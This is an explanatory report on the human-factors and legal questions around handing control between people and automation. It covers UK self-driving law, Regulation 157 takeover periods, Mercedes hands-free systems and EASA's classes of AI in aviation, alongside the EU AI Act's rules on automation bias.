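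The immunity in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has other exceptions, including unpaid tolls and offences that result from deliberately interfering with the car so that it drives itself where it should not. A person who claims the immunity must normally prove that the car was driving itself and that no transition period had run out. Evidence should be available if the car meets Regulation 157, which requires a device that records interactions between the system and the driver.

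If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation, and can also fine the responsible company for breaking the conditions. Compensation for victims is covered by an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which gives insurers the primary civil liability, as JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains. A victim therefore does not have to wait for a court to decide whether the person or the software was at fault.

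No car can be authorised under the 2024 Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government's consultation on the statement closed on 9 September 2026. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

Meanwhile, the government can put cars on a list of self-driving vehicles under the 2018 law. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars with Regulation 157 approval that covers British roads should qualify, but officials decide case by case. Listing affects insurance but does not give drivers the new immunity, which depends on authorisation.

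Manufacturers are still launching systems that leave the watching to the driver. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that a motorway system will reach Germany at the end of 2026 and a system for whole journeys, including city traffic, will follow in early 2027. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, reports that Mercedes-Benz classes the whole-journey system as level 2.

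The motorway system works at up to 130 km/h, the same limit as in Regulation 157, and its drivers must always be ready to take over. Two drivers could therefore travel on the same motorway at the same speed with their hands off the wheel, one required to watch the road and the other free to look at a screen. The ride itself would not remind either driver which rule applied.

### Ten seconds to take over

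Level 3 requires less attention from the driver than level 2. People cannot stay alert for hours watching for a rare fault, but most can notice a loud warning. It is less clear how quickly they can then understand the traffic well enough to drive safely. The process operators Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn what the plant was doing. A driver has much less to learn, but may have only ten seconds to learn it.

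*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence issued by Britain's Department for Transport in December 2025, asks what evidence there is that drivers can safely resume control after disengaging, and whether the law should set a minimum transition period. The 2024 Act establishes when liability returns to the user-in-charge. It requires a transition period long enough for that person to prepare and take control, but does not specify a number.

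The answer may not be a single number, because a driver who looks up from a screen among lorries merging before roadworks has much more to work out than one on an empty, straight motorway. Regulation 157's examples of unplanned handovers include bad weather, roadworks and a load falling from a truck, so the car tends to do the easy driving and return the harder parts. This is Bainbridge's paradox again, and drivers who get little practice may be less ready for those harder parts. The Department for Transport asks whether users-in-charge should have special training, and how often they should repeat it or take tests.

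Results from other workplaces give some reason for caution. In the air traffic simulator, students responded to conflicts the aid had missed more than ten seconds later with the resolving aid than with the highlighting aid. But those students got no warning that the aid had failed, whereas a level 3 car prompts the driver to take over.

The check on attentiveness is also limited. Under Regulation 157, a driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that he is mainly looking at the road ahead. But he may look without taking in what he sees, as some of Manzey's students did, and so miss the motorcyclist beside the car.

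The car, however, keeps driving during the transition period and then stops if the driver does not respond, so safety does not depend entirely on the driver. The British rules also give the user-in-charge a reason to look before acting, because the immunity for new mistakes ends as soon as he takes control. A longer transition period would give drivers more time to understand the traffic, but the car would have to detect problems further ahead, which it cannot always do.

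International rules are moving away from a fixed minimum for the transition period, the time in which the car hands control to the driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation in June 2026 that also covers fully driverless cars. An official expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The Department for Transport noted that the draft set no minimum transition period and left manufacturers to justify their choice in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. Negotiators changed the draft's fallback requirements before adopting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that has to justify its own figure could test drivers in the situations where its cars hand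 over control. Such tests would be more informative than a general rule if regulators examine them closely.

### Classes of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Its proposed third concept paper on AI describes three levels: assistance; cooperation and collaboration; and advanced automation. *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article from Halldale, lists the two classes within each level. The table relates them to the four stages and to the patient with falling blood pressure.

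| Class | What the AI does | Nearest stages | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the person with information | Acquisition and analysis | A screen displays "probable internal bleeding" |
| 1B | Supports the person's decision | Action selection | The screen also recommends fluids |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under human oversight, to serve the person's goal | Selection and implementation | A pump gives fluids to reach a blood pressure the doctor has set |
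| 2B, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Selection and implementation | The system and the doctor revise the treatment together |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | All four | The system treats the patient, and a doctor elsewhere can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | All four | The system treats the patient alone |

An unofficial guide, mefby's *EASA AI concept paper*, sums up cooperation as "the AI helps you reach your goal". In collaboration, the person and the machine pursue a goal together. The four stages do not capture this difference, because the machine may select and carry out the same actions in both cases. When collaborating, the doctor has to follow the system's goal as well as its actions, which may demand more of her attention.

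The boundary between 1A and 1B is the same as the one between status and command displays. Earlier experiments suggest that when the system is wrong, a hurried operator may be safer with a 1A system than with a 1B system. But a 1A system can still mislead, as Manzey's diagnosis-only aid did. Polyp software, which would also fall into 1A, may change how doctors search. A regulator therefore could not safely assume that an aid that only provides information leaves a person's judgement intact.

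At Level 2, which EASA describes as human-AI teaming, the AI takes decisions automatically under human oversight. This resembles a level 2 car, although the numbers match by coincidence. According to mefby, the person remains mainly responsible even in class 2B, so Bainbridge's objection about checking a computer's decisions in real time applies. EASA's guidance emphasizes making AI explainable, which could help, but explanations take time to read and did not make Patton's participants more accurate.

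Class 3A is closer to a level 3 car. In mefby's account, a person safeguards the system from a distance and can step in after an alert. That person does not have to watch constantly but may know little about the situation when the alert comes.

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, including human factors. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The November text is a draft for consultation, so it does not yet bind airlines or manufacturers.

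EASA wrote the proposal in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 14, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name and requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. But in Skitka's second study, teaching people about these errors reduced commission errors and not omission errors.
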